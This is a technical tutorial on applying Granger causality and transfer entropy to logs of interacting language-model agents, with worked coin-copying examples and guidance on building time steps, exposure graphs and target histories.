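# Measuring directed influence between language-model agents with Granger tests and transfer entropy

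## What the tests measure

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, with its own instructions, its own context (the text the model reads before each step) and sometimes memory and tools. Developers often put several agents on one job. For example, one agent plans while another writes code, or a group debates an answer before voting. Granger tests and transfer entropy are statistical methods for working out, from the log of such an exchange, which agent is influencing which. Granger tests were introduced in economics in 1969, and transfer entropy in physics in 2000. Both methods compare two forecasts of what an agent X does next, one based on X's past alone and the other on X's past together with the past of another agent, Y. If adding Y's past improves the forecast, Y's past contained information about X's next step that X's own past lacked.

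### Why agreement has no direction

Suppose two agents, X and Y, exchange messages for 200 turns while they screen job applications, and each ends every message with "accept" or "reject". The question is whether Y, the source, influences X, the target. The two agents give the same verdict on 90% of turns. X may be copying Y, or Y may be copying X. They may also be ignoring each other and reacting to the same application form, which would make the form a common driver. The 90% agreement rate is equally consistent with all three explanations. Scoring the similarity of the full messages, for example by the angle between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), does not help, because the angle from X's message to Y's is the same as the angle from Y's to X's.

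Comparing verdicts from the same turn can also miss influence, because X can react only to what it has already read. If X takes a turn to respond, its verdict at turn t reflects Y's verdict at turn t − 1, so the two columns of the log can look unrelated when compared row by row, even if X follows Y closely.

One way to add direction is to compare X's verdict now with Y's verdict a turn ago. In *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), Thomas Schreiber considered such a lag an improvement, but a somewhat arbitrary one, because it still mixes information that one system passes to another with information that both have through a common history or input. For example, suppose two agents both alternate between "accept" and "reject". Y's last verdict predicts X's next one perfectly, but so does X's own last verdict, so the agents may not have passed any information to each other.

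### Entropy and conditional mutual information

To separate what Y adds from what X's past already gives, one needs a unit for "how much is still uncertain". Entropy supplies it. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs per draw. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the unit is the nat, about 1.443 bits.

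Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty that remains about X on average once one knows Y. Mutual information is the difference that this knowledge makes:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent, and unlike a correlation coefficient, it detects any form of dependence. It is also symmetric, so Y gives as much information about X as X gives about Y. Conditional entropy is not symmetric, but Schreiber shows that its asymmetry does not indicate the direction of influence. H(X | Y) − H(Y | X) equals H(X) − H(Y), so the difference reflects only how much more varied one agent's behaviour is than the other's. Two agents whose behaviour differs in variety would show this asymmetry even if they had never interacted.

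What the problem calls for is conditional mutual information. For any three quantities A, B and C,

I(A; B | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | B, C).

Conditional mutual information is the number of bits B provides about A when C is already known. Conditioning on C can lower this number. For the two alternating agents, Y's last verdict provides one bit about X's next verdict, but none once X's own last verdict is known. Conditioning can also raise the number. Suppose Y tosses a fair coin each turn, and X switches its verdict on heads and keeps it on tails. Y's coin alone provides no information about X's next verdict, but the coin and X's previous verdict together determine it.

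### Granger's definition

The economist Clive Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, took up a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and turned it into a definition that one could test. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the present, and let σ²(X | U) be the variance of the error that the best predictor of X's next value makes when it uses U. Let σ²(X | U − Y) be the same error variance when the predictor may use everything except Y's record. Then Y causes X, in Granger's sense, if

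σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y).

If the same holds with X and Y exchanged, there is feedback. Influence in conversations ordinarily runs in both directions, so each direction needs its own score. Only the order of events in time distinguishes cause from effect in this definition. Granger's theory relies "entirely on the assumption that the future cannot cause the past".

Granger's definition of causality requires U, all the information in the universe, a requirement he called completely unreal. He replaced U with a finite set of recorded series, then replaced the best predictors with linear ones, since the best predictor may be nonlinear in complicated ways. He kept error variance as the measure of prediction quality because it is easy to handle, although he conceded that another measure might lead to a different conclusion from the same data. With these restrictions, "causality" in the paper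 means linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set of series.

A test of causality in mean can miss one agent's influence on another, for example when the source agent makes the target's price estimates more erratic without changing their average.

With only two series in the set, the definition becomes a regression:

Xₜ₊₁ = a₁Xₜ + a₂Xₜ₋₁ + … + b₁Yₜ + b₂Yₜ₋₁ + … + error.

Y Granger-causes X if any of the b coefficients differs from zero. An F-test on those coefficients is the usual way to decide. For the size of the effect, the standard measure compares the error variance of this regression with that of a regression without the Y terms:

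F(Y→X) = ln [ error variance without Y / error variance with Y ].

This quantity is zero when Y's past does not improve the prediction, and it grows as Y's past removes more of the error. It is not the F-test statistic, although both are written F.

### Transfer entropy and directed information

Schreiber started from the opposite end, with what would be true if Y had no bearing on X. In that case the probabilities of X's next state, given X's past, would stay the same when one also took Y's past into account. Transfer entropy measures how far the data depart from that equality. Write X⁻ and Y⁻ for the two agents' records up to turn t. Then

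T(Y→X) = I(Xₜ₊₁; Y⁻ | X⁻) = H(Xₜ₊₁ | X⁻) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | X⁻, Y⁻).

T(Y→X) is the average number of extra bits per turn needed to compress X's verdicts using only X's transcript instead of both transcripts. Calculating it requires choosing how many past turns of each agent to include. Schreiber leaves the length of the target's history open and notes that the source's history is usually limited to one step for computational reasons. The simplest version uses one past step of each, and *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025), a review of entropy measures, presents transfer entropy in that form.

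Schreiber tested transfer entropy on simulated systems whose true direction of influence he knew. In a row of 100 cells, each cell's next value depended on its own current value and that of the neighbour behind it, so information could travel only one way. Transfer entropy in the opposite direction was consistent with zero at every coupling strength. At one strength, the cells settled into a two-step cycle, much like the alternating agents. Mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit even though no information was passing between them, while transfer entropy was zero. With a different update rule and weak coupling, lagged mutual information missed a real influence. It was zero while transfer entropy was positive, because a neighbour's state mattered only in combination with the cell's own, as with the agent that switches its verdict on heads.

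Schreiber's last example used real data, the heart rate and breathing rate of a sleeping patient with apnea. Lagged mutual information was almost the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a wide range of measurement scales. He added that both signals might be responding to an outside trigger. The simulated cells are better evidence for the measure because he could check the answer there.

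A third quantity, directed information, is closely related. The information theorist James Massey defined it in 1990, and Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, give it as a sum over the whole record,

I(Yⁿ→Xⁿ) = Σ I(Y₁…Yᵢ; Xᵢ | X₁…Xᵢ₋₁),

which differs from transfer entropy by counting the source's current step as well as its earlier ones and by letting the history run back to the start. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, adopts it as the natural measure for a single language model that generates text token by token. The idea behind it has an apt origin. In the 1960s Hans Marko built a theory of dialogue between two interacting parties, with a forerunner of the same measure, and applied it to the behaviour of two monkeys. As Tsur and colleagues recount, he labelled one pattern "dictator": one animal's actions were the harder to predict from the joint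 past, and more information also flowed from that animal to its partner than came back.

### An agent that copies a coin

In a simple example, Y tosses a fair coin every turn and reports the result. X repeats Y's last report with probability 0.9 and otherwise reports the opposite.

X's answer at turn t depends on Y's toss at turn t − 1, and Y's toss at turn t is independent of everything before it. The mutual information between X's answer and Y's toss in the same turn is therefore exactly 0, and over a long log the two match about half the time.

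For the transfer entropy from Y to X, begin with X's own past. X's answers are noisy copies of independent tosses, so on their own they look like a fair coin, and H(Xₜ₊₁ | X⁻) is 1 bit. Now add Y's past. Given Y's last toss, X's next answer is a 90/10 affair, whose entropy is

H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits.

The difference is T(Y→X) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per turn. In the other direction, T(X→Y) = 0, because Y's next toss has an entropy of 1 bit whether or not X's past messages are known. The two scores detect the one-way influence from Y to X even though the agents' same-turn agreement in the log is no better than chance.

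Tsur and colleagues work through the noiseless version, in which the copy is always accurate. Over n turns, n − 1 bits flow from the coin to its copier and none flow back. The mutual information between the two complete records is also n − 1 bits, but it doesn't indicate the direction of flow.

Transfer entropy does not rise in proportion to the copying rate. It is 0.119 bits when X copies Y 70% of the time, 0.531 bits at 90%, and 0.919 bits at 99%. An X that contradicts Y 90% of the time also scores 0.531 bits, because it is just as predictable from Y. Transfer entropy therefore measures how strongly X depends on Y, but not whether X tends to agree or disagree with Y.

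Transfer entropy from Y to X also depends on Y's output varying. If Y reported heads on every turn and X always repeated it, T(Y→X) would be zero, because Y's constant record wouldn't help predict X's next answer. Neither transfer entropy nor a Granger test can detect the influence of an agent that always gives the same order and is always obeyed.

### When the two measures coincide

Granger's measure is a ratio of error variances and Schreiber's is a difference of entropies. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, showed that for variables with a joint Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to several variables) they are the same quantity up to a factor of two. The reason is short. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance σ²:

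H = ½ ln(2πe σ²) nats.

For a Gaussian, then, the uncertainty left after conditioning is fixed by the error variance left after regression. Subtract the entropy with Y's past from the entropy without it and the constants cancel, which leaves half the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances. Granger's measure is that logarithm without the half, so

F(Y→X) = 2 T(Y→X), with both in nats.

The result still holds when both regressions include other series, and when X and Y each consist of several variables. The units are easy to mix up. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026), for example, states the one-lag case in bits, as half the base-2 logarithm of the same ratio.

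Gaussian data have no nonlinear dependence, so a common reason for preferring transfer entropy, that it detects such dependence, doesn't apply to them. As *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) points out, the two linear regressions already capture the whole entropy difference, and nonlinear extensions of Granger's method add nothing.

Agents' verdicts are not Gaussian, however, so half of F need not equal the transfer entropy. In the coin-copying pair, with heads coded as +1 and tails as −1, the correlation between Y's last toss and X's next answer is 0.8. A linear regression therefore removes 64% of the variance, and F(Y→X) = ln(1/0.36) = 1.022 nats. Half of that is 0.511 nats, or 0.737 bits, but the true transfer entropy is 0.531 bits. The regression detects the link and its direction, but reading half of F as transfer entropy would overstate the size by about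 39%. For the agent that switches its verdict on heads, linear regression finds no link at any number of lags, although Y's coin and X's last verdict together determine X's next verdict.

| Behaviour of X and Y | Same-turn mutual information (bits) | Mutual information at one lag (bits) | T(Y→X) (bits) | Linear F(Y→X) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X repeats Y's last toss 90% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1.022 |
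| X switches its verdict when Y's toss is heads | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X and Y alternate in step | 1 | 1 | 0 | no error left to reduce |
| Gaussian values, X tracks Y's last value with correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 1.022 |

Barnett and colleagues note that a nonzero Granger measure implies a nonzero transfer entropy even outside the Gaussian case. The switching agent is a counterexample to the converse, since its transfer entropy is nonzero but its Granger measure is zero.

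### What each test assumes

A positive score on either test means that Y's past helps to forecast X, but Barnett and colleagues state that only perturbing a system and observing the result can unambiguously identify its physical causal structure. For agents, that means running X again with Y's message changed.

In their standard form, both methods also assume that the process is stationary, meaning that the statistical rules connecting the agents do not change during the record. Granger remarks that causality could otherwise exist at some times and not others, and he sets that case aside because it leads away from anything testable. Both methods also need some randomness in the target, X. If X's past determines its next step exactly, no uncertainty remains for Y to reduce, and Granger says his theory does not apply to such series.

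The two methods otherwise make different assumptions. The usual Granger test needs numerical data, assumes a linear relation, and requires the analyst to choose how many past turns to include. It takes little computation, and for large samples statisticians know what distribution its test statistic follows when there is no influence.

Transfer entropy makes no assumption about the shape of the dependence, and it applies to verdicts, tool calls or any other set of symbols as readily as to numbers. It is hard to estimate, however, because the probabilities in the formula have to come from a finite log. Barnett and colleagues warn that estimates made by sorting data into bins and counting often fail to converge on the right value, and in 2009 they knew of no general result for the distribution of the estimate. In the screening log, if each forecast uses the last five verdicts of both agents,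 there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible joint histories and only 200 turns from which to estimate what X does after each of them.

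## Preparing the log: time steps, variables and who could see what

Granger tests and transfer entropy both take a table as input, in which each row holds one step by the target agent X, what X had done before that step, and what the source agent Y had done by then. To build this table from a raw log of messages, an analyst decides what counts as a step, which property of each message to record, and which earlier messages X could have read. A wrong choice can produce a score of zero even when the link is strong.

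### Turns, rounds and clock time

A time step can be a turn (one message by one agent), a round (every agent acts once) or an interval of clock time. Rounds are convenient because each agent has exactly one entry per step, but a round number does not show who spoke first.

In a variant of the coin-copying example from the previous section, Y speaks first in every round and X repeats Y's toss in the same round, again with probability 0.9. Earlier tosses do not help to predict X's answer, so a test that uses only earlier rounds gives a transfer entropy of 0. If Y's history also includes the toss that X has just read, the transfer entropy is 0.531 bits, the same as when X waited a turn before copying.

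Counting the same round in both directions causes the opposite error. Because mutual information is symmetric, the score from X to Y is also 0.531 bits, even though Y speaks before X answers. Directed information counts the source's current step, so it has this problem if an analyst applies it in both directions to a log indexed by rounds.

| Source messages the test counts | Score from Y to X (bits) | Score from X to Y (bits) |
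|---|---|---|
| Earlier rounds only | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier rounds and the same round | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Everything written before the target began its reply | 0.531 | 0 |

Some systems rule out influence within a round by design. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates between three copies of one model. Each agent received the others' replies from the previous round, so a lag of one round is correct. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulates social networks containing persuaders, which argue for a fixed position, and persuadees, whose opinions can change. All the persuadees act on a snapshot taken at the start of the round, so the order in which the program runs them doesn't matter.

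Clock intervals have the same weakness as rounds. If Y posts at 10:00:05 and X answers at 10:00:40, a table with one row per minute puts both messages in the same row.

Splitting X's turns into smaller steps to get more data, for example by treating its written reasoning as one step and its final answer as the next, can misattribute Y's influence to X. In an experiment, Batra and colleagues took replies in which an agent changed its answer, stopped the agent after it had read the round's message but before it had written any reasoning, and forced it to choose. With Qwen3.5-9B, the forced choice matched the eventual answer in 65.4% of cases after a debate message, against 22.3% when the agent had reconsidered the question without seeing its peers' messages. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. In many cases, then, the peers' messages had settled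 the answer before the reasoning began. A test that counted the reasoning as part of X's own past would credit X with information that came from Y, so X's history should end when X starts to read the round's message.

### Agents that update at different times

Many systems have no rounds at all. Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, give a formal model of this case. The agents form a network in which an arrow from j to i means that agent i can receive agent j's replies. At each event, the model picks one agent at random, with equal chances, and that agent writes a new reply from the context

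cⁱ(k) = { cⁱ(0), xⁱ(k), xʲ(k) for every j with an arrow to i }.

Here cⁱ(0) is agent i's initial prompt, and xⁱ(k) and xʲ(k) are the current replies of agents i and j after k events. All other agents keep their current replies. In continuous time, this is equivalent to giving each agent its own random clock, all with the same average rate, and letting an agent update whenever its clock rings.

The replies X reads can therefore differ in age. In a network of ten agents, Y's current reply is on average ten events old when X reads it, and Y wrote it in the event just before X's only one time in ten. In half of X's updates, Y has written nothing new since X last replied. So no fixed lag counted in events matches Y's messages to X's answers.

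Copying every agent's current reply into every row solves the lag problem but weakens the score. Suppose Y reports a fresh toss whenever it updates, and X repeats Y's current report with probability 0.9 whenever it updates. With one row per event and one past value of each agent, the transfer entropy from Y to X is only 0.027 bits per event, because X does nothing at nine events out of ten and its last answer nearly always predicts its next entry. With one row per update by X, and Y's report as it stood at that moment, the score is 0.456 bits per update. The difference is more than a change of units. Ten events at 0.027 bits make 0.27 bits per update, because the event table does not show which of X's repeated answers were new decisions. (Even 0.456 is below 0.531, since X's previous answer was often a copy of the same report and already predicts part of the next one.)

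It is therefore safer to use one row for each decision by the target, X. The cut-off for each row is the moment when the system assembled X's context, because in the model of Krishnamurthy and colleagues that context stays fixed while the agent writes. Posting times can give the wrong idea of what X had read. If X starts a reply at 10:00:00 and posts it at 10:00:40, a message that Y posted at 10:00:20 appears before the reply in the log, but X had not read it when writing.

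### What to record from each message

The natural variable for trading agents is price. It needs no coding, and it shows the size and direction of each change but not the argument for it.

A label such as "accept" or "reject" is almost as simple, and counting methods can use it directly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues code each reply to a factual question as wrong, uncertain or correct. Suppose the question is where Alice left her book, and the right answer is "in the drawer". If Y persuades X to switch from "on the shelf" to "on the table", both answers are coded as wrong, so X's record shows neither the switch nor Y's influence.

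Coarse labels can also create a false link. Suppose X and Y cycle through the prices 1, 2, 3, 4 in step, without communicating. The analyst codes X's price as low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4) and Y's as odd or even. X's last label then gives no information about its next label, but the two agents' last labels together predict it exactly. With one past step of each agent, the transfer entropy from Y to X is 1 bit, although X's actual last price would have predicted the next one without Y.

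The source and target variables can be of different kinds. To test which part of a message influenced other agents, Batra and colleagues gave agents their peers' full replies, only the final answers, only the reasoning, or nothing. They report that the reasoning had more influence than the answer alone, although the effects of both depended on the model. A log that records only the verdict from Y's message may therefore omit most of what influenced X, even if X's own verdict is a good record of its response.

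Opinion scores can pick up movement that labels miss. After each round, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* puts a seven-point multiple-choice question to every persuadee and reads the probability p₁ to p₇ that the model gives each option. The score is

b = Σ pₖ (k − 1)/6,

which runs from 0 to 1. If an agent goes from 60% on option 5 and 40% on option 4 to 90% and 10%, its preferred option stays the same but its score rises from 0.60 to 0.65. In these simulations, agents rarely stated in their posts the shifts that the question detected, so the posts alone would have missed much of the movement. The score has its own limits. It covers only the opinion in the question, and it requires access to the model's probabilities. The analyst should also put the question to a copy of the agent's context, or else the question and its answer become part of what the agent reads next.

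With embeddings, the analyst does not have to choose a question in advance. Embeddings preserve much of a message's topic and wording, but two long assessments that differ only in their last word, "accept" or "reject", may have almost the same embedding. Also, with 1,000 numbers per message and 200 turns, a regression has more coefficients than observations, so the analyst has to compress the embeddings first and may discard the relevant part.

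Using the full text as the variable preserves everything the agent wrote. However, almost every message is unique, so a language model has to estimate the probabilities because counting how often one message followed another won't work. The log should include the full text whichever variable the test uses, because an analyst who has only the labels cannot recover the text to recode it later.

### What reached each agent's context

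A transcript lists what the agents wrote, but a given agent may have read only part of it, and may also have read things that no other agent sent it directly. The exposure graph records which agents could have seen which other agents' output, and when.

The graph has to cover more than messages addressed to X. Y may post a broadcast, edit a file that X later opens with a tool, or leave a note in a shared memory. If X's memory stores a remark by Y at turn 5 and retrieves it into X's context at turn 60, a test that looks back five turns will miss it. A long conversation can also push Y's message out of the context before X acts. The simplest reliable method is to save the whole context that the model received at each step and label every item with its author and how it arrived.

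This record should include background material even if nobody asked the agent to use it. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) reports that a passage placed directly before a task can change a model's decision. The main experiments were short and involved no retrieval, so they don't show whether such effects last through a longer run.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* has a useful format for an exposure log. Each entry gives the author, the receiver, the delivery path and the persuader who originated the position. Agents repost one another, so without the last field, a claim that Y made and a third agent passed to X would appear to come only from the third agent. The study comprised 4,400 runs on five networks of 18 to 42 agents. When two persuaders competed, direct exposure to a persuader predicted the next round's change in opinion, and posts relayed by peers had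 a smaller but measurable association with it. The paper reports these results as associations because exposures were not assigned at random.

### Exposure and realised influence

Reading a message does not mean acting on it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, build their model on this difference. Their log records each message's sender, recipients, text, declared belief and time. The exposure of agent i to agent j is a weighted count of the messages that j sent and i received:

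Aᵢⱼ(t) = Σ κ(t − tₘ) qₘ,

where the sum runs over those messages, tₘ is the time of message m, κ gives older messages less weight, and qₘ is a quality weight. Dividing by i's total exposure gives the share Wᵢⱼ. Realised influence is a second set of shares,

Cᵢⱼ = (Wᵢⱼ πⱼ)^(1/β) / Σₖ (Wᵢₖ πₖ)^(1/β).

The factor πⱼ is agent j's "social power", which is higher when agents who are central in the network read j. The number β is the width of attention. Suppose X gets 50%, 30% and 20% of its exposure from three equally powerful agents. At β = 1, their influence shares equal their exposure shares. At β = 0.1, the first agent has 99.4% of the influence, and at β = 10 the three are nearly equal, at 35%, 33% and 32%.

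Liu and colleagues calculate Cᵢⱼ from exposure and an assumption about attention, not from observed behaviour, so an analyst cannot use it as the ground truth for checking a transfer entropy score. It is a prediction, and they tested it in two ways.

One test varied β in group reasoning tasks where each agent held different facts and a central agent insisted on a wrong answer. With eight agents, the group's accuracy was 8.3% at β = 0.1 and 73.3% at β = 10. Without the stubborn agent, it was 58.3% and 71.7%. β was a setting in the program that wrote the prompts. For each agent, the program included messages from peers in order of Cᵢⱼ until those peers covered 90% of the total, and it withheld the rest. In one task, an agent had to choose a refuge after a chemical spill. At β = 0.1, it received only the central agent's message and chose a site whose access road had washed out. At β = 10, it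 also received the two decisive facts and chose correctly. The experiment therefore shows what happens when agents receive fewer messages, not whether agents given the same messages concentrate on a few. In such a system, the list of recipients overstates what each agent could see, and only the finished prompts give the correct graph.

The other test used a simpler setting, where agents estimated a number, and compared the group's average estimate with the average predicted from C. The prediction accounted for 74% of the variance, against 28% for a plain average of the agents' initial estimates. This supports the model for whole groups but doesn't test the weight of any single link. Liu and colleagues also report that the gap between predicted and actual beliefs stayed within a theoretical limit in all 254 cases. This adds little evidence, because they calculated the limit from the errors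 in the same runs and their theorem guarantees the result.

Batra and colleagues provide better evidence that exposure and influence differ. They kept a message's text identical and changed only the stated author. Agents gave the text substantially different weight when the prompt attributed it to themselves instead of to another agent. An exposure graph that counted messages would have been the same in both conditions.

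### Links that cannot exist

Exposure does not prove influence, but there can be no direct influence without it. In Liu and colleagues' definitions, every arrow of realised influence must also be an arrow of exposure. Pairs without exposure can therefore serve as negative controls, because their direct influence is known to be zero. Any positive score for these pairs must come from something other than direct influence.

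Indirect influence complicates the choice of control pairs. Suppose six agents work in a chain and each reads only the agent before it. Of the 30 ordered pairs, five are direct links. Another ten run forward through at least one intermediary, so the source can still influence the target, and a test that looks only at those two agents may correctly give a positive score. The remaining 15 run backwards and have no route, so only these are clean controls. Even when the links run from Y to X, Y has no route through an intermediary that read Y's message only after sending its own last message to X.

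A positive score on a clean control has several possible causes. The two agents may have a common driver, which is likely when both run on the same model and receive the same task. The whole group's behaviour may have drifted during the run, or the estimator may give positive scores on short records. The exposure graph may also be missing a link, such as an unlogged file that both agents used, in which case the pair was never a valid control.

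Low scores on the controls are meaningful only if the controls resemble the pairs under test. Agents that exchange messages often work on the same part of a job and read the same documents. Unconnected agents may have less in common, in which case the controls would understate the effect of shared inputs. A closer match could be modelled on the reflection condition in the study by Batra and colleagues, where the same agents answer the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing their peers' replies, so every pair is a negative control.

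### Fields the log needs

For each step by each agent, the log should contain:

- the run, the agent, and the model, instructions and sampling settings in force at that step;
- a sequence number, the time when the system assembled the context, and the time when it posted the output;
- the complete context in its original order, including anything that came from memory, tools, files or broadcasts;
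- the author, writing time and delivery path of each item in that context, and the original source if another agent relayed it;
- any message addressed to the agent that the system withheld, shortened or summarised;
- the full text of the output, its recipients, and any tool calls or changes to shared files;
- steps at which the agent had a turn and did nothing, so that silence does not look like missing data;
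- the coded variable and the rule that produced it, with answers to any opinion questions stored separately;
- inputs that several agents received, such as the task, a shared document or news from outside the system.

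## Conditioning on the target's own history

A transfer entropy or Granger score for Y's influence on X depends heavily on how well the log captures X's past. If that record is too short or contains errors, Y's past can improve the forecast of X by filling the gaps, which makes the score positive even though Y had no influence. If the record is very long, it may already contain the information Y is about to pass on, so the score can be zero even though Y does influence X.

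### A shared starting point

Suppose two agents, X and Y, are each for or against a proposal. At the start of every run, a developer tosses a coin to choose one position for both agents. They never exchange a message. On each turn, each agent independently keeps its position with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An analyst pools many runs and asks whether Y's position after one turn, Y₁, helps predict X's position after two turns, X₂.

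It does, if the analyst ignores X's own past. Three chances to switch lie between Y₁ and X₂: Y's one turn and X's two. The positions differ if exactly one or all three of these turns produce a switch, which has probability

3 × 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.1³ = 0.244.

Both positions are equally common overall, so

I(X₂; Y₁) = 1 − H(0.244) = 1 − 0.802 = 0.198 bits.

Now condition on X₁, X's position after one turn. X₂ depends only on X₁ and on a fresh random draw that has nothing to do with Y. Its entropy given X₁ is H(0.1) = 0.469 bits, and knowing Y₁ as well changes nothing:

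T(Y→X) = H(X₂ | X₁) − H(X₂ | X₁, Y₁) = 0.469 − 0.469 = 0.

All of the 0.198 bits came from the coin toss at the start. Schreiber describes a similar case from physics, in which researchers calculated how fast information travelled through a lattice from the delay at which mutual information between two points peaked. In one counterexample, the calculated speed was higher than any signal could reach. Much of the shared information came from a common history that had partly synchronised the lattice. Schreiber's preliminary results suggested that conditioning on that history resolved the paradox.

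The effect of a shared start like this fades over a long run. After ten turns by Y and eleven by X, the two positions share less than 0.0001 bits of information. The problem is therefore worst in short debates, where copies of one model may open with the same answer and have only a few rounds to diverge.

### Errors in the recorded history

The zero score above depends on an accurate record of X₁, X's position after one turn. Suppose instead that the log records X₁ incorrectly one time in five, at random, but records Y₁ and X₂ correctly. Call the recorded value X₁′.

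Without Y, the analyst predicts X₂ from X₁′. The two differ if X switched and the record is right, or if X did not switch and the record is wrong, so they differ with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The remaining uncertainty about X₂ is H(0.26) = 0.8267 bits.

With Y₁ added, there are two cases:

- X₁′ and Y₁ agree in 69.2% of runs. The record is then right with probability 0.948, because Y₁ usually matches X's true position. X₂ matches the record with probability 0.858, which leaves 0.5885 bits of uncertainty.
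- X₁′ and Y₁ disagree in 30.8% of runs. The record is then right with probability only 0.468, and X₂ is close to a coin toss, with 0.9981 bits of uncertainty.

The average is 0.692 × 0.5885 + 0.308 × 0.9981 = 0.7146 bits. The test therefore gives

0.8267 − 0.7146 = 0.112 bits

of influence from Y to X, when there is none. Y₁ improves the forecast because it is further evidence of where X really stood. More runs would not help, since the estimate would settle ever more firmly on 0.112.

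This kind of error differs from randomness in the agents' behaviour. X's 10% chance of switching is also noise, but it does no harm because X's next step starts from the switched position. *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems* (2015) calls noise that is part of the process dynamical noise, and noise that contaminates the measurements but leaves the process unchanged observational noise. With observational noise, an analyst can condition only on the contaminated past. *The Sensitivity of Trivariate Granger Causality to Test Criteria and Data Errors* (2019) simulated three linked series and found that changing the strength of the dynamical noise left the rate of false links near the expected 5%. With only 50 observations, the rate was 20% to 30%, depending on how the series were linked, but the noise level still made little difference.

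An automatic classifier that labels messages "for" or "against" makes mistakes on X's next message as well as on its earlier ones, so both contain observational noise. If it is wrong one time in five on both X₁ and X₂, the false score falls to 0.035 bits but stays positive, even though Y does not influence X. The score falls because errors in the outcome make X harder to predict with or without Y.

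Errors in Y's labels are less dangerous for this test. If they are independent of everything else, they weaken a real link but cannot create a false one when X's history is complete and accurate. An analyst who can check only some of the labels by hand would therefore do better to start with the target's. Y becomes the target when the analyst tests the opposite direction, so both agents' labels eventually need checking. It also helps to simulate two agents that ignore each other, add labelling errors at the measured rate, and calculate the score. A link in the real log that scores no higher than the simulation may be due only to misclassification.

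### Private reasoning, memory and instructions

An error-free log can still omit part of X's history, because an agent may have private reasoning, stored memories and instructions that never appear in its messages. *Assessing transfer entropy from biochemical data* (2021) warns that transfer entropy can be positive without a causal link when some of a system's states are unobserved. Language-model agents normally have unobserved states unless the developer saves them.

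Private reasoning can lead to the same calculation as a faulty classifier. Suppose X has a private leaning that persists from turn to turn with probability 0.9, and X posts the opposite of that leaning one time in five. The log contains every post exactly as X wrote it, but not the leaning. If Y's position began from the same coin toss as X's leaning, the analyst again finds 0.035 bits from Y to X.

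X's history still has to end when X starts to read Y's latest message, but it should include X's reasoning from earlier turns. Suppose X concludes at turn 10 that a candidate is unsuitable but says so only at turn 12. If the history leaves out the reasoning from turn 10, a similar message from Y at turn 11 looks like the cause of X's statement.

Instructions usually stay fixed during a run, but they can create a false link between agents when they vary between runs. Suppose a developer privately tells both agents to be lenient in half the runs and strict in the other half. Each verdict follows the instruction 80% of the time, independently on every turn, and the agents never communicate. With one past verdict from each agent, the transfer entropy from Y to X is 0.049 bits, because Y's verdict adds information about X's instruction. With five past verdicts from X, it is 0.013 bits, because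 those verdicts already provide most of the information about the instruction. With the instruction itself in the conditioning set, it is zero. A standing instruction affects every turn, so the false link does not fade as the run goes on, unlike the one created by the coin toss at the start of a debate.

A longer visible history can thus partly substitute for hidden state, though logging the state is better. If X retrieves one of its own old notes from memory, that note also belongs in the conditioning set, because it is part of the information X had before it read Y's message.

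Two recent papers condition on more than a list of past labels. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) measures whether a message improves the prediction of the receiving agent's action once that agent's action history and context are known. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) gives a language model the target's earlier posts as text and measures how well the model predicts the next one. Using text avoids the errors of a separate classifier, but it still leaves out any reasoning or instructions that were not saved.

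### Choosing the history length

Once the record is as complete as possible, the analyst must choose k, the number of past steps of the target X to condition on. In principle, the whole past is best. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, advise letting k grow without limit so that nothing from the target's own past is mistaken for transfer from the source. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) gives the same general advice, with some exceptions. In practice k is finite, and *Quantifying Causal Coupling Strength* (2012) objects to transfer entropy partly because the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

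If the history of X is too short, the score attributes to Y information that X's own past already contained. In the previous section, two agents cycled through the prices 1, 2, 3, 4 without communicating, and coarse labels produced a false score of 1 bit. X's labels ran low, low, high, high. One past label isn't enough to distinguish the first "low" from the second, but two past labels determine X's place in the cycle, and the false bit disappears. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008) show in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* that a history of k = p − 1 steps is always enough for a pattern that repeats every p steps. That would be three labels for the price cycle, although two are enough here.

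When agents talk in both directions, no finite history length k is guaranteed to remove the effect of X's own past, because that past can influence X through Y after any delay. For example, X may raise an objection at turn 3 that Y includes in a summary at turn 40. If X then repeats the objection, a test that conditions on ten turns of X's history treats it as new information from Y.

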